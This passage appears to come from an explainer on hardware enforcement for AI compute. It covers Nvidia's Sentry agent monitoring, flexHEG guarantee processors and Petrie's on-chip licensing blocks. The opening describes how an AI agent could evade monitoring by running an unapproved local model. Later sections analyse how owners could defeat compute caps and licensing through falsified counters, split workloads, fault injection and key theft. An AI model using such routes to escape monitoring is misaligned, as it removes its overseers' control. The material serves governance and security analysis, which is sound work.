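Tower can inspect only the traffic that passes through it. WWT, a company that builds data-centre systems, points out that this excludes traffic on InfiniBand, a fast network that some Nvidia systems use to connect GPUs for training. That traffic travels through separate network cards called SuperNICs. Argus can still find information about these connections in the host's memory, but Tower cannot inspect their contents.

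Nvidia's answer is Astra, a system in which the DPU manages the SuperNICs. Nvidia says customers using the host cannot alter or bypass the policies the DPU installs on those cards. The operator can use these policies to restrict which computers can communicate, but not to detect whether a permitted message contains stolen data.

An agent might also avoid the monitored model by downloading a small open-weight model and running it on the Vera CPU. That model's instructions would never cross the network, so the strongest part of Sentry's design, control of the only path to the monitored model, would no longer apply. OpenShell might block the download, and Argus might notice the unapproved program.

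### One supplier on both sides

Nvidia makes the Vera CPU, the GPUs that run the model and the DPU that monitors the agent. Schilling makes this point in the headline *NVIDIA überwacht NVIDIA* ("Nvidia monitors Nvidia"). A single design mistake or the theft of Nvidia's software-signing keys could affect both the monitor and the system it monitors. Vellante raises a commercial concern, that Sentry strengthens Nvidia's hold on the companies that build around its products.

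Anyone can inspect OpenShell's code, and IT之家 reports that Nvidia has contributed it to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, an industry body that oversees open-source projects. Security companies can supply their own classifiers and receive Argus's findings in their monitoring systems. Nvidia argues that AI developers, businesses and hardware suppliers should share responsibility for safety.

These measures let outsiders check many of Sentry's decisions, but its isolation still depends on BlueField-4's hardware and built-in software. An independent laboratory would need access to both to test Nvidia's central claim properly.

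Sentry enforces rules on what agents may do, but the business that runs the system sets those rules. A business that wanted to run a dangerous agent could write rules that allowed it.

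## A guarantee processor sealed in with the AI chip

Sentry protects a business from its own AI agents, but it gives no assurance to a government that distrusts the business. The flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG) proposal addresses that case. Each AI accelerator would share a sealed enclosure with a guarantee processor, a small secure core that checks, and can block, whatever enters or leaves the accelerator. If the owner tried to break in, the enclosure would erase the unit's secret keys and might also destroy the accelerator.

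The concept comes from David Dalrymple (davidad), a researcher at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). An early outline, *flex HEGs memo* (2024), calls the secure core a "compliance processor" and suggests that programs should have to pass through it to reach the accelerator. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) develops a fuller design, and a three-part study commissioned by ARIA followed in April 2025.

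The guarantee processor could keep records. For example, it might sign a statement that a model took fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, which the owner could show to a regulator without revealing anything else about the model. The processor could also block any work that would break a rule. This prevents violations that punishment might not deter, but it gives great power to whoever sets the rules.

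### Where the guarantee processor could go

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* compares several ways engineers could add these checks to an accelerator. The quickest tend to be the least secure.

| Where the checks run | What they must trust | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Software on the server's CPU | Keys and protected modes built into the CPU and accelerator | The owner can run other software without the checks |
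| Firmware on the accelerator's own control cores | The manufacturer's closed design and its secure boot | A precisely timed voltage fault can defeat secure boot on an unprotected chip |
| A plug-in monitor | Readings that the accelerator and server supply | A skilled owner could falsify the readings on the way |
| A network card on the data path | The accelerator's readings about its internal work, but not about traffic through the card | It misses traffic that stays inside the rack |
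| A block inside the accelerator chip | The manufacturer's wiring of the block to the rest of the chip | It takes years to reach most data centres |

The companies EQTY Lab and Mithril Security were already working on the software option in 2025. EQTY Lab's system uses keys inside the CPU and GPU to sign records of the programs and data in a training run. These records can show what a developer did on a machine, but they cannot stop the developer from using the machine for something else.

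Firmware could have more control. Nvidia's GPUs reportedly contain 10 to 40 small control cores, some of which can access all of the chip's memory. New firmware on these cores could make the GPU stop unless it received regular approval. However, the manufacturer would have to sign that firmware, and outsiders would struggle to confirm what it did because the chip's design is secret.

A plug-in monitor needs less help from the manufacturer than a processor sealed in with the chip. It could read the accelerator's memory directly, much as Sentry's Argus reads a host's memory, but the readings would pass through components that the owner controls. In 2025, Nvidia's protected mode for confidential work also blocked other companies' devices from reading the accelerator's memory.

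Building the guarantee processor into the AI chip itself offers the best protection because attackers find it hard to alter signals that never leave the silicon. It also prevents thieves from diverting accelerators before the guarantee processor is added, which they can do if a factory adds it as a separate part. For separate parts, Petrie and colleagues suggest pairing the two cryptographically, so that the accelerator would not work without its guarantee processor.

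Adding a block to all the leading chip designs might take one to four years. Older chips would then remain useful for frontier AI for another 2.7 to 3.9 years, so the full changeover would take 3.7 to 7.9 years.

Petrie and colleagues preferred a separate chip despite the supply-chain risk, because rival parties could inspect it more easily than a block within a proprietary GPU. They would publish its design and compare it with scans of randomly chosen chips. Each unit could also contain three guarantee processors from different manufacturers and act on the answer at least two of them gave.

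### The interlock

An interlock is a guarantee processor that sits on the accelerator's data path. If all data and instructions have to pass through it, the owner cannot give the accelerator any work without the interlock detecting it. The interlock can block work by not passing it on. It can also treat the accelerator as a black box, so one interlock design could suit chips from several manufacturers.

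An interlock closer to the accelerator sees more but has to work faster. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* gives rough estimates of the computing power needed to encrypt and authenticate traffic at three points around an Nvidia H100:

| Traffic | Data per second | Share of the H100's computing power |
|---|---|---|
| Between the GPU and its own memory | 3,000 gigabytes | About 11% |
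| Between GPUs over NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection | 900 gigabytes | About 3% |
| Between the GPU and the wider network | 128 gigabytes | About 0.5% |

The study recommends using the slowest of these connections, with the interlock built into a network card. Amazon already installs its own network cards in Nvidia's racks, so a card from a supplier other than Nvidia can work there.

However, a network card misses much of what the GPUs do. In Nvidia's NVL72 rack, 72 GPUs exchange data over NVLink without using the cards. An interlock on the cards could only monitor the rack from outside, as if it were one very large accelerator. To monitor activity inside the rack, the interlock would have to read the GPUs' memory and trust the readings, as a plug-in monitor does.

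### Capping the computation behind a model

Suppose a treaty forbids training any model with more than 10²⁶ operations. A large training run uses thousands of accelerators, so no single guarantee processor can measure the total alone. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* sketches a way for them to count together:

1. The operator switches each accelerator off and on again to clear its memory. Its interlock creates a new session number and sets a counter to zero.
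2. The interlock counts the accelerator's operations, using the chip's performance counters, the instructions it receives or its power use.
3. When the accelerator sends a result to another, the interlock attaches a log of every accelerator that contributed to the result and how many operations each performed. Authentication lets the receiving interlock confirm that the log came from a genuine unit.
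4. The receiving interlock adds any new accelerators to its own log. For those already listed, it keeps the higher count.
5. If the next operation would take the total above the cap, the guarantee processor blocks it.
6. When the finished model leaves the system, the guarantee processor signs a certificate. This can give the full log or state only that the total was below the cap.

The log needs a separate entry for each accelerator because a running total would count some work twice. Suppose accelerator A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to B. B performs 1,000 more and sends its result back with a total of 3,000. If A added this to its own 2,000, it would get 5,000, although the two accelerators performed only 3,000 operations. Separate entries give the right answer:

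| Event | A's log | B's log |
|---|---|---|
| A performs 2,000 operations | A: 2,000 | B: 0 |
| A sends its result to B | A: 2,000 | A: 2,000, B: 0 |
| B performs 1,000 operations | A: 2,000 | A: 2,000, B: 1,000 |
| B sends its result to A | A: 2,000, B: 1,000 | A: 2,000, B: 1,000 |

With a cap of 3,500, A could perform another 500 operations on this result before its guarantee processor blocked it. For a cluster of a million accelerators, the log would take up about 30 megabytes, far less than the gigabytes that accelerators normally exchange.

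The total is only as reliable as the counters. An owner who made every accelerator report half its work could train a model of twice the permitted size. Petrie and colleagues note that the guarantee processor can at least rely on its own clock. Multiplying the elapsed time by the accelerator's top speed would give an upper limit on the number of operations, but it would count idle time as work.

A developer could also train a model up to the cap, save it and load it into a "new" run disguised as training data. To prevent this, the interlock would log a hash of all data from outside. An auditor could inspect the data and sign the hash, or the system could delay the data before letting it in. With a three-month delay between runs, a developer would need ten runs and more than two years of waiting to reach 10²⁷ operations. A delay of a few seconds might stop a developer from combining several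 simultaneous runs.

A cap on linked chips would rely on encryption keys instead of counting. The guarantee processors in a proposed group would confirm each other's identities and add up the speeds of their accelerators. If the sum was below the limit, the chips in the group could communicate with each other at full speed. The group's connection to anything else would be too slow for several groups to train one model efficiently. The group could still send out backups quickly, provided that no one else could decrypt them. Petrie and colleagues suggest exempting small groups from all other rules.

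### When an update fails to arrive

Rules would need to change as AI develops, so the guarantee processor accepts new firmware if enough authorised parties have signed it, for example five of seven governments. An owner who disliked a new rule could choose not to install the firmware containing it, so Petrie and colleagues propose a licence that expires after a period such as three months and names the oldest firmware version still allowed. The guarantee processor blocks the accelerator unless it has a current licence and runs an allowed version.

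The licence can arrive by any route, including a one-way connection that lets no data out, so the accelerator does not need internet access. The guarantee processor needs a reliable clock, because if it counted the accelerator's working cycles instead, an owner could leave the chip idle and save permitted time for later.

This dead man's switch would let the signing parties stop every accelerator by refusing to renew the licences. To limit that power, designers could have an accelerator fall back to permanent basic rules if its licence expired, allowing only small clusters or approved models. But nobody could force an owner to update the fallback, so a security flaw in it might remain for the life of the chip.

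### Detecting a break-in

Manufacturers have sealed cryptographic processors against tampering for more than 20 years. They often embed a fine conducting mesh in the enclosure wall and measure its electrical properties, which change if a drill breaks the mesh. Other sensors can detect lasers, radiation, and unusual voltages or temperatures. A battery keeps the sensors running when the unit is unplugged, and Petrie and colleagues' design treats the loss of both power sources as tampering.

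AI accelerators are harder to seal because they produce so much heat, up to 1,200 watts for an Nvidia B200. Petrie and colleagues calculated that if 700 watts passed from a GPU through a copper wall 2 centimetres thick, the inner face would be 42°C hotter than the outer one. They suggest a sealed liquid loop that passes heat to a second loop outside. Another option is a wall of metal-coated foam, which would let air through but leave no straight path for a probe.

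The enclosure could hold one accelerator or a whole rack. A rack-sized enclosure would be quicker to design, but technicians could not open it for repairs, and hardware fails often. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,000 GPUs, the run was interrupted 466 times in 54 days. A sealed rack would need spare accelerators inside, and an attacker who opened it would gain access to every accelerator in it.

In April 2025, only four devices on sale had the highest rating under FIPS 140, the US government standard for cryptographic hardware. Nobody had publicly broken them, although researchers had defeated an older IBM device. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* still judges that states can probably defeat the best existing enclosures. The cost of defeating each unit is unknown, and it matters because a state might need to open thousands of them to train a forbidden model.

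If inspectors can visit, a tamper-evident enclosure may be enough. It shows that someone has broken in but does not react, so it probably needs no battery or destructive mechanism. It would not stop a government that openly abandoned a treaty and expelled the inspectors.

### Destroying the accelerator

When an enclosure reacts to tampering, it first erases the secret keys, so the unit can no longer sign statements or decrypt protected data. It can also disable the accelerator permanently. One method discharges capacitors into the chip at a damaging voltage. Another sets thousands or millions of one-time switches, called antifuses, to stop the chip's circuits from working. A more experimental method burns the chip with nanothermite, which releases intense heat when a small electrical pulse ignites it.

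*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* keeps the sensors and the destructive mechanism entirely separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody can trigger them remotely. The guarantee processor has to accept updates and handle data from outside. If it could order destruction, an attacker who found a bug in it or stole enough signing keys might destroy every accelerator in a country at once. With the two separate, the same attacker could block the accelerators but not destroy them.

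Separation does not rule out every remote attack. Because the sensors react to physical conditions, an intruder who controlled a data centre's cooling system might be able to imitate a heat attack. Petrie and colleagues require that no attacker be able to trigger the response on many units at once. They also warn that GPUs' high operating temperatures may affect how engineers calibrate the sensors.

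A false alarm would destroy a working accelerator. Petrie and colleagues leave the acceptable rate to later testing. For illustration, suppose an operator has 100,000 separately sealed accelerators, worth $40,000 each, and each unit averages one false alarm in 1,000 years. The operator would lose about 100 accelerators a year, worth $4 million, or 0.1% of the total. At one false alarm in ten years, the loss would be 10,000 accelerators and $400 million a year.

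Faults with a shared cause could do more damage than scattered ones. A bad batch of sensors, or a power cut that outlasted the batteries, could destroy many accelerators at once.

Erasing only the keys would make false alarms less damaging, since the manufacturer might be able to inspect the unit and return it to service. But an owner who had broken in could keep using the accelerator if it worked without the keys. Designers could encrypt some firmware that the accelerator needs, but one leaked copy might unlock every unit.

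### How much the guarantee processor has to see

Counting operations is easier than working out their purpose, because an accelerator spends most of its time multiplying matrices whether it is helping to train a new model or answering questions with an existing one. To tell the two apart, a guarantee processor needs several kinds of evidence, often from many accelerators.

Power use is hard to falsify without altering the hardware, but it reveals only the broad type of work. Network traffic shows how accelerators are dividing up a job. According to O'Gara and colleagues, frontier training runs have recognisable features, such as the number of accelerators, steady use near top speed and certain communication patterns. A classifier could look for these features without seeing the developer's code, but its result would be an informed guess. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*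 notes that researchers still needed to collect examples of permitted and forbidden workloads to develop and test such a classifier.

Greater certainty requires access to the accelerator's instructions and memory. One method saves hashes of the memory at random moments. The developer later gives an auditor the matching memory contents, along with the code and data that show how the accelerator got from each memory state to the next. This provides strong evidence but reveals the developer's secrets to the auditor. A second method lets developers use the accelerator only through approved functions. This makes the checks simple, but developers have to change how they work.

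In the study's preferred method, the developer's software declares each operation as it happens, for example "multiply these two blocks of memory and store the result here". The guarantee processor records the declarations and checks them by repeating a random sample of the calculations. The record can then show whether the accelerators were training a model, and perhaps by what technique.

The study suggests a guarantee processor powerful enough to repeat the work of one of the 192 computing units in an Nvidia Blackwell GPU. If it checked one operation in every 192 at random, it would have a 0.5% chance of catching a single false declaration, but a more than 99% chance of catching at least one if the owner made 1,000 of them. This assumes that the guarantee processor reads the real contents of memory. An accelerator that could supply false contents might pass every check.

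The records would also be large. The study estimates that each accelerator would produce about 10 kilobytes per second, so a cluster of 100,000 would produce a gigabyte every second. The guarantee processors would have to summarise the records continuously, and each type of rule might need a different summary.

Even a complete record would not reveal intentions, such as whether an owner who uses AI to find security flaws plans to repair or exploit them. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* therefore predicts that regulators will also need inspections, whistleblowers and intelligence gathering.

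### Disguising and splitting work

An owner who wanted to fool a classifier could add irrelevant calculations to a forbidden training run. If the owner didn't mind getting caught, they could keep altering the run until the classifier accepted it. The extra calculations would make training less efficient, so even an imperfect classifier might slow the owner down.

Deception is riskier for an owner who wants to appear compliant, because regulators could save the records and recheck them years later with a better classifier. Keeping the classifier secret would also make it harder to fool, but secrecy conflicts with the plan to let rival states inspect the whole system.

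The owner could instead split the work so that each part looks harmless. O'Gara and colleagues describe how this could defeat a cap on linked chips. Several clusters, each below the limit, train copies of the same model on different data. The clusters periodically average the adjustments each copy has learned. The cap is meant to make this exchange too slow to be useful. But if the owner breaks into a few units, those can link the clusters while the rest stay sealed. Developers are also finding ways to train models over slower connections, which makes the cap less effective even if no one breaks in.

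A developer could also train several specialised models, each below the computation cap, and use an outside program to send each question to the most suitable one. Each guarantee processor would be checking a complete, permitted model and could not directly detect that it was part of a larger system. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* argues that smaller parts should limit how capable the whole system can become. Regulators could lower the cap to account for such systems and look for developers who run many similar training jobs at once.

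An owner might also export a permitted model and keep training it on accelerators without guarantee processors. According to the study, this is unlikely to add more capability than a tenfold increase in computation would. Because that is a wide margin for a treaty, the study recommends cautious limits on which models may leave the system.

### Cost, schedule and prototypes

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests that AI developers might tolerate extra costs of 1–2% in ordinary circumstances, 5% if regulations required it and 20% with high-level support. These figures are targets rather than forecasts. Petrie and colleagues expected the guarantee processor to be cheap compared with the accelerator and saw no major reason for the enclosure to be expensive, but they gave no price for either.

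The 2025 study estimates that an outside group could develop a working system for between $10 million and $100 million. Its estimates for the separate projects total roughly 40 to 90 person-years, excluding the work of combining them. If the parts fitted easily into existing data centres, deployment could begin in two to four years. Otherwise, it would have to wait for manufacturers to redesign their accelerators. The study's target of large-scale use by 2027 was at the most optimistic end of that range.

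To save time, the plan starts with a tamper-evident enclosure and gives stronger protection a lower priority. The first version would therefore suit a country that admitted inspectors, but would be much weaker against one that did not.

In 2024, Petrie and colleagues reported that work had begun on a proof of concept made from off-the-shelf parts, costing less than $5,000 per unit, mostly for the AI processor. They did not intend it to meet all their security requirements. By April 2025, a flexHEG prototype could take detailed power measurements, which tests part of the monitoring but not the enclosure or the interlock.

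In Dalrymple's original, more ambitious vision, the devices would enforce the rules automatically, have no software bugs, and never report to anyone. Authorities would not need to know who owned them. In the talk *flexHEG*, Dalrymple cites a project by DARPA, the US military's research agency, as proof that engineers can write software with no exploitable bugs.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, which Dalrymple co-wrote, concludes that key parts of this vision are probably out of reach, at least for early versions. Many safety properties cannot yet be defined precisely enough for a chip to check them. New hardware would also need occasional inspections before anyone could justify trusting it so completely, and inspectors would need a register of who owns the hardware and where it is.

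Research funders have raised similar doubts about how much chips can verify. *New funding round on hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs)* gives priority to projects that check and enforce rules locally, to protect privacy. It also suggests that mechanisms that verify one specific property, such as the country a chip is in, might be easier to build and more desirable.

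## Thousands of small off-switches inside one AI chip

A flexHEG unit relies on its guarantee processor, so an owner who bypassed that processor would have an unrestricted accelerator. In 2025 James Petrie, who also worked on flexHEG, proposed a design with no central secure core. Instead, the AI chip itself contains thousands of small circuits called security blocks. Each block controls a minor but necessary part of the chip and stops that part unless a remote authoriser keeps renewing its permission.

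### The firmware design that came first

The blocks enforce offline licensing, under which an AI chip works only while it has a current licence from a regulator. The chip needs no live connection to the regulator, because its owner can deliver licences as small files. O'Gara and colleagues divide any such scheme into a licence, a meter that measures use, and a means of slowing or stopping the chip. Intel already sells a related product, Intel On Demand, which lets customers buy licences to unlock certain chip functions.

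*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) describes a version that manufacturers could add to existing chips through a firmware update. Each licence is valid for one chip, carries a serial number and grants a set number of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a processor's work. The paper's example licence grants 10¹⁵ cycles, which a chip running at 1.7 billion cycles a second would use up in about a week. When the chip starts or its allowance runs out, the firmware checks for a correctly signed licence with a higher serial number than any used before. If there is none, the chip does not compute.

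The approach was attractive because it looked quick to build. Petrie estimated that a proof of concept would take three months and a more robust version six months. Nvidia's documentation suggested that the H100 already had most of the necessary features, since it checks the signature on its firmware and rejects outdated versions. Petrie could not tell whether the chip had enough protected memory to record used licences.

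However, the design has only one barrier to break, because one program controls the whole chip. An owner who got altered firmware past the signature check, or disabled the halting mechanism, would unlock the whole chip. If the manufacturer ever signed firmware with a security flaw, an owner could do the same by exploiting the flaw, and could continue indefinitely by declining all later updates. Petrie did expect physical attacks to need expensive equipment and to be hard to repeat on thousands of chips.

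### One licence, from nonce to allowance

The 2025 design moves the decision into the blocks. Suppose one block controls a switch that sends data left if the first bit of the data's address is 0 and right if it is 1.

1. The chip powers on. The block's usage allowance starts at zero, so the switch does not work.
2. The block creates a random nonce from electrical noise.
3. A small controller on the chip collects the nonces from all the blocks, and the owner sends them to the authoriser.
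4. If the authoriser approves, it uses its private key to sign a licence for each nonce.
5. The block receives its licence and checks the signature with a public key built into its wiring. It also checks that the licence matches its current nonce.
6. If both checks succeed, the block adds a set amount to its allowance.
7. Each time the switch routes a piece of data, the allowance falls by one. At zero, the switch stops.

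If a licence granted 10¹⁴ operations and the switch performed a billion a second, the licence would last about 28 hours. An idle switch uses none of the allowance, so an owner could save some for later by leaving the chip on but unused.

The block's security does not depend on any outside component, so a compromised controller could lose or garble a licence but could not forge one. The main type of block also stores no secret, so an attacker would gain nothing by scanning it or measuring its power use.

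Other blocks might control the circuits that add numbers. Petrie would place blocks where a small added delay would not slow the chip. The transistors that check permission would sit directly beside those that do the useful work, so tampering with one group would risk damaging the other.

### Why silence stops the chip

The authoriser may not know where a stolen chip is. The thief may have shielded it from radio signals and kept it off the internet, so no "off" command could reach it. The blocks therefore act as dead man's switches, like CIDER's timer, and stop once their allowance runs out.

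Lawful owners can lose contact too. To keep running chips supplied, Petrie suggests licences that last for days and backup routes such as a satellite link or a hand-carried storage device. A restart is harder because it sets every allowance to zero, and the blocks then create new nonces that earlier licences do not match. A data centre that lost power and its network connection together could not use its chips again until it could send out the new nonces and receive matching licences. CIDER approves the next start in advance, but Petrie's main type of block keeps no record while the power is off.

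### Fitting 10,000 blocks on a chip

Most of each block is a circuit for checking signatures made with the Elliptic Curve Digital Signature Algorithm (ECDSA), a long-established method. Petrie cites a compact version with fewer than 9,000 logic gates. At four transistors per gate, that makes 36,000 transistors, which Petrie rounds up to 40,000 for the whole block. An Nvidia H100 has 80 billion:

10,000 blocks × 40,000 transistors = 400 million transistors

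400 million ÷ 80 billion = 0.5% of the chip

This treats a share of the transistors as a share of the area and does not count the extra wiring. Petrie acknowledges that so many blocks could complicate the chip's physical layout.

The nonces must not repeat, because an owner could then reuse an old licence. Each nonce has 128 bits, which allows 2¹²⁸ possible values. Petrie assumes a million chips whose blocks each use two licences a day for five years:

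10,000 blocks × 1,000,000 chips × 2 × 5 × 365 ≈ 3.65 × 10¹³ licences

3.65 × 10¹³ ÷ 2¹²⁸ ≈ 10⁻²⁵

The paper's calculation lists 1,000 blocks per chip, but its total requires 10,000. The result is the chance that one new nonce matches any nonce with an existing licence. Even if every block on all those chips created a new nonce every second for a year, the chance of any match would be about 1 in 30 million.

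That holds only if the nonces are truly random. If a fault left just 64 unpredictable bits, about one new nonce in 500,000 would match an old one. Petrie suggests combining several sources of noise, so an attacker who biased one would not control the result.

An authoriser serving those million chips would have to sign 20 billion licences a day, or about 230,000 a second. It could sign them in batches, but each block would then need extra circuitry to confirm that its nonce belonged to the batch.

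The nonces also have to leave the data centre, which Petrie notes may worry operators who keep their chips off the internet. Petrie estimates about 10 kilobytes per chip, but 10,000 nonces of 16 bytes each would come to 160 kilobytes. With two renewals a day, a cluster of 100,000 chips would send out 32 gigabytes daily. Because nonces look random, an inspector could not easily distinguish them from encrypted secrets.

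### How many blocks an attacker has to defeat

Defenders of a computer usually have to stop every attack, while an attacker needs to succeed only once. Petrie argues that the blocks reverse this, because the attacker has to get past thousands of them without breaking the chip.

The argument is strong if an attacker has to alter the blocks one at a time. The main adversary in the paper is a secret project with $1 billion that wants to unlock at least 10,000 chips. With 10,000 blocks on each chip, the project would have to alter at least 100 million circuits, and its budget would allow at most $10 for each. The usual tool for editing a finished chip is a focused ion beam, and Petrie notes that the most common type cannot resolve the smallest features on an advanced AI chip.

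The argument is weaker if the attacker needs only part of the chip. A modified program might use only the routes that no block controls, so Petrie proposes auditing the layout to confirm that several blocks guard every route. Even then, the attacker only has to defeat the smallest group of blocks that guards a useful amount of computing power, which may be far fewer than half. If a chip had 2,000 separate computing units with five blocks guarding each, for example, defeating five blocks would free one unit. To protect the rest of the chip's value, designers would also have to put blocks on the routes that all the units share.

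The blocks also share a power supply and usually a clock, so fault injection can disturb all of them at once. Petrie replies that such faults are unreliable and would have to succeed in thousands of separate circuits. But they don't have to succeed in every circuit at once. Suppose each disturbance had a 1% chance of making any given block accept a false licence, and a block that accepted one stayed unlocked. Unlocking a single block would take 100 attempts on average. Unlocking all 10,000 would take only about 970, because each attempt would act on every block that was still locked.

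Two of Petrie's other precautions therefore matter more than the number of blocks. Blocks could run their checks at random times, so that one disturbance would disrupt few checks. They could also contain detectors that reset the allowance to zero after a disturbance, which would stop an attacker's successes from accumulating. A false alarm, however, would halt part of a lawful owner's chip until a new licence arrived.

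### One design and one key

Because the blocks are identical, if one had a logical error that let it accept an old licence, all 10,000 blocks on every chip would have the same flaw. Petrie suggests producing several physical layouts from the same logical design. This would hinder an attacker who had learned where to cut one layout, but every version would still contain the logical error. Separately designed blocks would offer better protection.

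Someone working for the designer or the factory could also put a backdoor into all the blocks. As with flexHEG, Petrie proposes comparing a random sample of finished chips with the audited design.

A thief who stole the authoriser's private key could sign valid licences for every block without attacking any of them. Destroying every copy of the key would permanently disable the chips. Keeping backups in several places protects against destruction but makes theft easier. Petrie therefore recommends that several independent parties sign each licence, as with flexHEG's firmware. If five of seven parties had to sign, a thief would need five keys, and the chips could keep working if two keys were lost. Each block would have to check several signatures, or the parties would have to combine theirs into one.

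Petrie builds the public key into the wiring so that nobody can set it wrongly or change it later. This also means nobody can replace it if the matching private key is stolen. Chips already in use would accept the thief's licences for as long as they work. Using a different key for each batch of chips would limit the damage to one batch, but the factory would then have to alter at least one of the masks, the patterns it uses to print the circuits, for every batch.

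### Blocks that work in different ways

Petrie would mix several types of block on each chip so that one discovery could not defeat them all.

| Type of block | What counts as a valid licence | What an attacker would target |
|---|---|---|
| Main design | A signature on a random nonce | The random number generator, the signature method or the private key |
| Counter | A signature on the block's identifier and a count of the licences it has used | The memory that stores the count |
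| Shared key | A reply made with a secret key that the block and the authoriser both hold | Either copy of the key |
| Shared bits | Selected bits from a long secret list | The list, or the bits that earlier licences have revealed |

The counter type needs about 2,000 antifuses to record daily licences for five years. Setting an antifuse takes a high voltage, which several blocks would probably draw from one source. If an attacker disabled that source, the count might stop rising, which would let an old licence work again. An advantage of the counter is that the authoriser could predict each nonce, so in principle a data centre would not have to send nonces out.

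The shared-key type uses AES-256, a standard cipher. Both the chip and the authoriser have to keep the key secret, and Petrie recommends a different key for every block so that extracting one key does not unlock other blocks. If all the blocks on a million chips used this type, the authoriser would have to protect 320 gigabytes of keys.

The last type uses no cryptography. The factory programs 10,000 secret bits into each block and gives the authoriser a copy. A random nonce selects 50 positions, and a valid licence contains the bits at those positions. Each licence therefore reveals part of the secret to anyone who intercepts it. To slow this down, Petrie would license these blocks monthly and allows for about 100 licences over five years:

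100 licences × 50 bits = 5,000 bits revealed, or half of the secret

Unknown bits in the next licence: 50 ÷ 2 = 25

Possible combinations: 2²⁵ ≈ 34 million

With a delay of one second per guess, trying every combination would take just over a year. The figure of 5,000 is a worst case. Some positions would come up more than once, so 100 licences would reveal about 3,900 different bits on average.

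However, the calculation assumes an average nonce. With half the secret known, about one nonce in 2,100 would have 13 or fewer unknown bits, leaving at most 8,192 combinations. If the owner could request new nonces freely, at one second each, finding an easy one and guessing the answer would take about three hours instead of a year. A block could prevent this by keeping each nonce until a valid licence arrived, but the proposal does not specify this.

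If different types of block guarded different routes on the chip, an attacker who broke one type could use the routes it guarded. Passing every route through at least one block of each type would be more secure, because the attacker would have to break them all, but less reliable, because a lost key or a design fault in any one type would stop the whole chip.

### What AI-aided cryptanalysis means for signed licences

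The signature method is the most serious shared weakness. Anyone who could calculate the private key from the public one could unlock every ECDSA block that used that key pair, whether a chip had one block or 10,000. In 2026, AI models made several discoveries relevant to this risk, one of which was reassuring.

ECDSA depends on an agreed elliptic curve, a type of equation. The US standard of 2000 included curves generated from "seed" numbers the National Security Agency (NSA) had supplied without explanation. Some people suspected the NSA had searched for seeds that produced a secretly weak curve. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) traces the seeds to timestamps. Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, reproduced the result with an ordinary random number generator started from the clock, and calculates that this method gave the NSA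 barely 30 bits of freedom, or about a billion possible choices. The best-known theory of how the NSA could have hidden a weakness relied on 70 bits.

The finding makes a deliberately planted flaw in these curves very unlikely. This helps Petrie's design because the proposal considers states that may secretly know of cryptographic flaws. But the finding does not rule out a natural weakness that nobody had noticed when the curves were chosen.

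In December, official statements disclosed new weaknesses in other or related methods without identifying them. On 2 December, ONCD, NSA, and CISA, three US government bodies responsible for cybersecurity, announced that AI companies had made discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. They saw no "immediate and widespread threat" to it. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet.

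The companies did not name the affected methods, but they support a faster move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers and uses different mathematics from older public-key methods. This suggests that the weaknesses are in the older methods. ECDSA is one of them, but the companies' statements do not establish that it is affected.

This uncertainty alone is a problem for a method built into wiring. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027, which mostly means replacing software and keys. A security block's wiring can't be replaced that way. Chips stay in use for years, so one that relied only on ECDSA could become easy to unlock while it was still valuable. The 2024 firmware design could switch to another method through an update, as long as the signature protecting the update was still secure.

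Petrie anticipated this danger and recommended that some blocks use quantum-resistant signatures and others use no cryptography. The US standards institute, NIST (2026), assessed the research that Anthropic reported and remains confident in its post-quantum standards. But the 0.5% estimate covers only ECDSA blocks, and Petrie gives no transistor count for a post-quantum block.

Designers would also have to choose the replacement carefully. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a post-quantum signature method that NIST was considering but had not adopted. HAWK had survived two years of expert review before an AI model found the attack in about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000. The attack cut the expected work of recovering a key for the smallest version of HAWK from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. If a manufacturer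 had built that version into a chip, no update could have repaired it.

Shared-key blocks look safer for now. The same model improved an attack on a weakened form of AES-128 that uses only seven of the usual ten rounds of scrambling. The attack is far too demanding to carry out and does not break the full cipher. Petrie's blocks would use AES-256, a stronger version.

### What a licensed chip can still do

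A security block checks whether the chip has permission to work but does not examine the work. An owner could obtain licences for medical research and use the chip to train a model for cyberattacks. The authoriser would have to find out some other way before it could refuse the next licence, and even then the chip would keep working until its allowance ran out. Petrie's proposal does not cover the authoriser's decisions.

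This narrow role also limits abuse. A correctly built security block can only permit or stop one small function. Unlike the secure core in the Secure Heterogeneous Architecture, it cannot rewrite the main processor's memory. One of Petrie's requirements is that nobody can use the blocks to steal data or change results.

Petrie suggests that later versions could use licences that cover only a particular model or approved type of work, and blocks that sign a record of the computations they allow. Such blocks would need to recognise the work passing through them, a problem flexHEG's designers have not solved. They would also be larger than the simple blocks in the 0.5% estimate.

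Even simple blocks could fail and stop a lawful owner's chip. If each had a one-in-a-million chance of a fault, about 1% of chips with 10,000 blocks would contain a faulty block. Petrie expects the usual methods for testing chip components to control this risk.

Nobody has made a chip with these blocks, and the proposal includes no simulation or detailed layout. A leading chip designer would have to cooperate, and the blocks, like a guarantee processor built into the chip, would take years to reach most data centres. In 2024 Petrie suggested starting with firmware licensing and moving to more secure hardware in two to four years, with the same licence format for both. The embedded blocks would complicate that transition, because a regulator that had been issuing one licence per chip would have to issue thousands for each.

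## Software attacks on management processors

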